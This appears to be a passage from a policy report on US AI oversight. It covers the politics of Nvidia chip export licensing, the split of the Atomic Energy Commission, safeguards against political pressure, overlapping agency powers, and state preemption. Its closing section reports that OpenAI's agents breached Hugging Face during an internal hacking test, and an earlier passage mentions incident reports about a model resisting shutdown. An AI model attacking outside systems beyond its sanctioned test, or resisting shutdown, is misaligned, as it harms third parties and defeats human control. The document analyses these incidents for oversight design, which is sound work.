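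BIS's own statute contains a similar tension. The Export Control Reform Act sets a policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The same passage requires officials to consider the effect on the American economy first and to restrict exports no more than necessary, so an official can cite the Act to justify either blocking or allowing a sale.

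### Nvidia's chips as a test

The Biden administration barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that the company could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales.

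Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips (Reuters, *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses*, 2025). Officials had apparently concluded that export bans were pushing Chinese companies to develop their own chips, though they kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin designs off limits (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disagreed, arguing that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers and that its next chip would probably be worse (Reuters, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

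This was a policy disagreement, and the President was entitled to take a side. The important question for BIS is whether it first assessed for itself how the chips would affect China's military. Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, that Trump was "directing you to approve licenses". They noted that the Justice Department had recently called such chips "integral to modern military applications" (Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*). In January 2026, a month after the announcement, BIS issued a rule that replaced its presumption of refusing licences with case-by-case review.

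By 11 May, BIS had used that discretion to approve 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had requested. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which released the licensing records in November, pointed out that more than 30 per cent were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule had added significant national-security requirements.

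The committee's percentage overstates the problem. Of the four companies it named, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved the licences, apart from a brief February listing of the other three that the Pentagon withdrew, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent's 150,000 chips were about 17 per cent of the total. BIS cut Alibaba's request from roughly 950,000 chips to 75,000, but it gave Tencent all the chips it sought, although the Pentagon had listed the company since January 2025. In June, while those approvals were in place, Commerce barred Canadian hospitals from using Fable.

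The government's 25 per cent share creates a further conflict, because the government now earns money when BIS approves exports. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, and the government's share of that would be about $600 million. The money goes to the Treasury's general revenue, so BIS does not gain directly, but a White House that wants revenue has one more reason to press BIS for approvals.

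Nvidia may also have influenced enforcement. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Lau and colleagues cite The New York Times for this account and note that a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family affected his decisions, but have published no finding that they did.

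Policy tightened again in November, after the Megaspeed affair had become a scandal and both parties were demanding stricter controls. Commerce restricted remote access to advanced chips and put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, including chips that BIS had already approved. That month Trump also pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned over the scandal, and it did. The H200 case shows that BIS's statutory duty to restrict dangerous exports gave it little protection when the President and a major exporter wanted the same thing. It does not show that a promotional mission inside Commerce caused the reversal, since the decision came from the President.

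### Separation inside one department

Commerce has already tried to separate export promotion from export restriction. Its International Trade Administration both promoted and licensed exports until 1987, when the department moved licensing into a separate bureau, now BIS. As a result, licensing officers do not work for managers whose job is to increase sales. But both agencies answer to the Commerce Secretary, who can overrule either.

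A new AI office in Commerce would be in the same position. Separation would help career testers resist colleagues in trade promotion and make casual contact with company lobbyists easier to control. It would give testers much less protection against pressure from the secretary or the President. CAISI's place inside NIST, a science agency with a long tradition of neutrality, did not stop the interventions of 2026.

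### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear regulators also first tried to separate promotion from regulation within one agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In 1961 the commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same five commissioners still oversaw both jobs.

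The arrangement worked badly when regulators needed evidence that promoters controlled. Reactors have emergency cooling systems to keep the core from melting if a large pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water did not reach the simulated core the way engineers had expected. Regulators wanted more safety research, but the division that developed reactors controlled the budget and prioritized a new design, the breeder reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind its cooling rules.

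Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Reactor development and weapons work went to a new research agency, which became part of the Energy Department three years later. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Congress gave the NRC its own research office, so it could commission safety studies without asking the agency that promoted nuclear power for money. The Act also required quarterly reports to Congress on serious incidents at nuclear plants.

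The split changed control of safety research much faster than it changed attitudes. The NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff, licences and rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators.

The split also failed to keep politics out permanently. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors, and the next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner.

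AI differs from nuclear power in ways that weaken the comparison. Congress could divide the AEC because it already contained a working regulator with experienced inspectors and binding rules. CAISI has about 30 staff and no enforcement powers, so moving it out of Commerce would produce only a small testing office. The government also employed many of the country's leading reactor scientists, some of whom exposed the cooling problem. Most experts on frontier models work for the developers, so company influence is a bigger danger for an AI regulator.

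Officials across the government also want to promote AI, so moving regulation out of Commerce would remove only one source of pressure. The NRC's research office may be a more useful precedent, because an AI regulator with its own testers and budget could form its own view before anyone tried to dictate one.

### Seven safeguards

Congress has several ways to give a new agency the political insulation Rasser wants, but few of them help much against a conflicting mission. Congress would have to remove that mission from the statute.

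| Safeguard | White House direction | Company influence | Conflicting mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Written findings | Strong if outsiders receive them | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deadlines | Moderate | Depends on the default | Weak |
| Court review | Strong against unfair restrictions | Weak against leniency | Weak |
| Fixed terms | Weak | Weak | None |
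| Conflict-of-interest rules | None | Strong | None |
| Reports to Congress | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Published criteria make it harder to treat two companies differently for the same flaw, whether the pressure comes from the White House or from a rival, but only if the criteria are specific. BIS published its January chip rule, but the rule called for "case-by-case" review, so outsiders could not tell why Tencent got everything it asked for and Alibaba got a small fraction of its request.

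A written finding separates the technical assessment from the political decision. If BIS had been required to write one for the H200, its analysts would have had to estimate how much 880,000 chips would add to China's military computing power. Trump could still have approved the sales, but with that estimate on record. The finding would also have exposed any tendency to play down military risks for the sake of exports. Since the White House can stop publication, as it did in June, the law should require the finding to go to Congress and the secretary at the same time.

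Congress could set deadlines for publication as well as for decisions. For example, CAISI might have to publish each assessment within 60 days of a model's release, so that a pause could not last indefinitely. Deadlines for decisions need more care. The American AI Security Act's default is to allow release when a review runs late. This guards against stalling to block a model, but a White House that wanted to help a company could tell the reviewers to work slowly so that its model would be released by default.

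Court review has a similar bias, giving agencies a reason to be lenient because they risk lawsuits mostly when they are strict. A developer whose product the government blocks has a strong incentive to sue, and a judge can ask whether the reasons were political. People who might be harmed by a lenient decision usually have no comparable remedy, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

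Fixed terms have lost most of their value since the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies. They also don't help when a post is vacant, and CAISI has had no permanent director since July. Congress could make the centre's most senior career scientist the acting director automatically whenever the post falls vacant, so that the secretary would not choose one.

Conflict-of-interest rules address company influence most directly. They can require officials to sell their shares, stay out of cases involving former employers and wait before taking a job in the industry. Clear rules could also have helped Burns by stating which past jobs disqualify a director and for how long. But ethics rules cover personal interests, so they would not apply to the government's own 25 per cent share of chip sales. The main criminal law on financial conflicts also exempts the President.

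Reports to Congress can reveal all three kinds of pressure, but their effect depends on who receives them. In December 2025 Meeks and Warren asked Commerce to disclose every H200 approval within 48 hours. The public got the figures eleven months later, when Brian Mast, the Republican committee chairman, used a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the committee release licensing data if secrecy would harm the national interest (Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026)). Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, could not release the records himself. If the law required the agency to send its findings to the senior members of both parties, an administration's allies could not keep the findings from the opposition.

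## Which other agencies would gain, lose or share powers

A new AI regulator would deal with companies that several other agencies already investigate, buy from or license. The main bills would leave most of those agencies' powers in place but contain few rules for settling disagreements between agencies.

| Agency | Relevant work today | Likely effect of a new AI mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Acts against unfair or deceptive practices | Duplicates some investigations |
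| CISA | Warns and helps victims of cyberattacks | Duplicates incident reports; CISA would depend on receiving them |
| State Department | Licenses military technical data | Some of the regulator's tests would depend on its permission |
| Energy Department | Guards nuclear secrets | The regulator would depend on its findings |
| Defense Department | Buys AI and reviews export licences | Leaves purchasing alone; could replace its say over exports of models |
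| Medical, vehicle and financial regulators | Supervise products and firms that use AI | Replaces little; they would depend on the regulator's findings |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for months and that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy materials, and plans to question top executives.

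A senior official said the FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company that advertised secure testing while knowing that its agents could reach the internet might have deceived its customers. Unfairness is harder to prove because the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

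The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general consumer-protection law. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Such an order could require regular outside assessments of OpenAI's safeguards. If Congress also created an AI office in the Commerce Department, two federal agencies could give OpenAI different instructions about the same safeguards.

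The FRONTIER Act would give the FTC more to enforce, because large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and the FTC could act if a company's claims were false. The Justice Department could sue over some of the same statements, because the bill separately forbids knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany new models. But the bill's clause on emergency orders would bind the FTC too, so the agency could still stop misleading advertising but could not restrict a model on the grounds that a catastrophe was imminent.

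Keeping the FTC's separate role would add a second enforcer. However, the FTC might not be independent of the President, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

### Incident reports and CISA

Representative Nathaniel Moran sponsors two bills that would send reports of the same incident to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act would give developers 15 days to inform Homeland Security. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days to inform Commerce, which could share the report with intelligence agencies and the police, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The FRONTIER Act would also require a report to Commerce, within 72 hours. If all three became law, a developer whose model resisted a shutdown might have to file three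 reports under three definitions of an incident.

CISA warns hospitals and power companies about new attacks, so it urgently needs these reports, but the FRONTIER Act does not provide for sending them to CISA. The House text restricts access to staff with a "specific need to know", although state attorneys general may sign up to receive copies.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave CISA a larger role. CISA and CAISI would have helped open-source maintainers find and fix flaws in their software, partly through controlled access to frontier models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until 2035. That law protects companies from some legal claims when they share this information.

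House Republicans have since proposed placing a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board in CISA. According to ExecutiveGov, it would investigate the causes of major incidents but could not regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. The board would complement a new regulator. But because it could open an investigation only by majority vote, it might start slowly or decline a politically awkward case.

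### Foreign testers and the State Department

A law that requires AI safety tests could conflict with export law. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that tests of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons can produce information controlled by BIS or, under stricter rules, by the State Department. Sharing that information with a foreign colleague is a deemed export and can require a licence, which may take a month or more.

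Suppose a British biologist in California grades a model's answers about dangerous microbes. If the answers describe how to produce a pathogen on the Commerce Department's list, she may not need a licence, because Britain belongs to a 43-nation group that cooperates against chemical and biological weapons. If they describe how to turn anthrax into a military weapon, the State Department probably has to approve her access, because its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. That approval could arrive after a 30-day government review had ended.

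A government laboratory can avoid the problem by using only American testers, but it would face the problem again when it told a developer's foreign engineers what to fix. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

Bloomfield and colleagues want both departments to publish guidance and to exempt approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. The departments could do this without Congress, but a law that made testing mandatory should require the exemption. Otherwise, one agency could fine a developer for a delay that another agency caused. Bloomfield and colleagues also see a benefit in the present rules. Developers have a reason to test a model before releasing it to the public because they may be liable if it gives controlled information to foreigners.

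### Nuclear secrets and defence contracts

A civilian regulator would need the Energy Department to judge AI models' answers about nuclear weapons, but the department has little power of its own over commercial models. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising existing laws for overseeing these models.

The June draft would have given the department more work without making it a regulator. According to FedScoop, the department would have run testbeds with NIST and the National Science Foundation, and led international work on AI standards jointly with NIST. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes much further, and its compulsory tests would duplicate CAISI's work unless Congress divided the subjects between the department and CAISI.

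The Defense, State and Energy departments help review export licence applications. All three could lose influence if the government restricted models through emergency orders instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult only the new Under Secretary for AI Security before suspending a model, even one the armed forces used.

The Pentagon would continue to decide what it buys, so a developer could satisfy the new regulator but still lose its defence contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. The FRONTIER Act also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the regulator would have little authority over military uses.

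Congress can use purchasing rules to limit government use of Chinese models, which a US regulator would struggle to control because it could not make their developers submit to a test. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the CHINA FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

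### Medicines, vehicles and finance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of unsafe cars, and bank regulators examine lenders. These agencies look at how a product or firm performs. A frontier regulator would not replace them, because it would examine the general-purpose models that those products and firms use, mainly for catastrophic risks. If a model recommended the wrong dose to a patient, for example, the case would still fall to the FDA.

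These agencies would benefit from the AI regulator's technical findings. If a company's X-ray-reading software is built on a frontier model, an update to the model could change the software's accuracy. Reports on each new model would alert the FDA to the change, although it would still have to test the medical product.

Emergency orders create a more serious conflict. If Commerce suspended a model, a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's software might stop working within hours. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act requires consultation with medical or financial regulators first. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, but to spare hospitals, the Secretary would need to know which ones depended on the model. Congress could require the issuing agency to call the affected regulators before an order took effect, unless even a few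 hours' delay would be dangerous.

### Ways to divide authority

Most of the bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, name a lead agency and tell it to consult others. This makes one official responsible and allows a quick decision. But the official can ignore the advice, so Congress should require the other agencies to give their views in writing and the official to answer any objection in writing, even if this has to happen after the decision.

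Congress could instead order several agencies to write a joint rule. This prevents contradictory rules but can take years. In 2010, Congress ordered the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, and five financial regulators took more than three years to finish it. Joint rules would suit incident reporting better than model testing, because a reporting form does not have to change whenever models improve. Commerce and Homeland Security could agree on one form and one deadline, and both would receive every report.

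A central tester would spare every agency from hiring its own AI specialists. Suppose CAISI found that a model could break into hospital networks. BIS could restrict foreign access, the FDA could examine medical products that used the model, and the FTC could check the developer's advertising against the finding. Each would act under its own law, so CAISI would not need enforcement powers.

This arrangement would give CAISI, an office of about 30 people, a lot of work. A mistake by CAISI, or political interference like the interference it faced in 2026, would also affect every agency that relied on its findings. Congress could reduce that risk by letting an enforcement agency ask an Energy Department laboratory for a second opinion. Developers might tell CAISI less if half a dozen enforcers could use what they disclosed, so mandatory access matters more under this plan than under the others.

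### State enforcers under a floor and a ceiling

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. A federal floor sets a minimum but lets states keep stricter rules, while a ceiling bars states from requiring more.

States already regulate AI developers. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it violated consumer-protection laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, and the legal research group LawAI considered the June draft's duties similar. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026), the draft's ban on state laws regulating models would have ended after three years, and states could have continued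 to regulate how people use AI.

The FRONTIER Act bars states from exceeding federal requirements on catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reporting, and the bar has no expiry date. Representative Obernolte's office argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. That is a reasonable argument for standardizing reporting, since fifty versions of the same form would add cost and little safety, but it is a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring a better audit than the federal one.

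The bill would keep laws that apply to everyone, so the attorneys general could probably continue their consumer case. It is less clear whether they could obtain an order governing how OpenAI tests its models. One clause protects general laws without qualification, but another protects consumer laws on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on how developers train, evaluate or release models.

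In return, the bill would give states a role in enforcing the federal law. A state attorney general who signed up could receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million a day. But a Justice Department lawsuit over the same violation would block or pause the state's case, which could proceed only if the federal one ended without a binding decision. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and settle cheaply.

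If federal law set only a minimum standard, or floor, California could require a report within 24 hours and enforce the rule in its own courts. Representative Trahan's November revision would set a floor, as would a separate bill that Representative Lieu is drafting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a federal ceiling. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different bargain that Senate negotiators considered in September. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the government block unsafe models.

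The Senate draft would replace the lost state rules with more federal protection for the public than the FRONTIER Act would. Even so, barring stricter state rules would make safety depend more on the White House, since the President can dismiss the heads of federal regulators but not a state attorney general.

### The Hugging Face breach under each design

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 during an internal test of hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

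The table assumes that each bill was already in force, with its agency and rules in place, and that reporting deadlines ran from 20 July.

| Law or bill | Who would have been told | Who could have examined the model | Who could have ordered a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Under Secretary, by 23 July, and state attorneys general who had signed up | A licensed auditor, if the Under Secretary required it | Unclear: the Commerce Secretary, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
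| Trahan's November revision | Unclear until she publishes the text | Unclear | The Office of AI Security |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear: Homeland Security, by 4 August, if the breach counted as outside testing | Unclear: CISA could inspect to check compliance with an order | Unclear: Homeland Security, on the same condition |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce, by 27 July, if it had designated the model | No one named | No one named |
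| American AI Security Act | Apparently no one, because the model was unreleased | The NSA, but only once OpenAI prepared to release it | No one before then |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No one automatically | The Energy Department, on request | No one |
| Export law | No one | No one; BIS could demand records if it suspected a violation | No one |
| Existing FTC law | No one automatically | No one; the FTC could demand documents and testimony | The FTC, after a settlement or a successful case |

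The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report because it lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, though it does not define the term. The damage to Hugging Face alone would not have required one, because it was below the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm. The same threshold makes an emergency order uncertain. The Secretary could argue that agents able to break into one company might attack a hospital next, but would need evidence that the risk was material and foreseeable.

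The Under Secretary could have required a new audit without meeting that threshold. The auditor could have recommended stronger barriers around OpenAI's tests, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to build them. Trahan's proposed corrective orders would fill this gap if her final text covers internal testing.

Export law offers much less. An order against foreign users might even have excluded OpenAI engineers the company needed to repair the model. If the agents had copied controlled code to a computer abroad, BIS could have investigated a possible illegal export.

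None of the reporting deadlines would have made OpenAI disclose its role sooner, because it did so within a day of discovering it. The longer delay was the week between the end of the attack and that discovery. An office that received Hugging Face's report on 16 July could have asked every frontier developer whether it had been running hacking tests that week. The FRONTIER Act would let a victim report an incident to Commerce, but Hugging Face would first have had to suspect that a frontier model was responsible. The company would more naturally have called CISA, which under that bill would have no power to question the developers and no right to see their reports.
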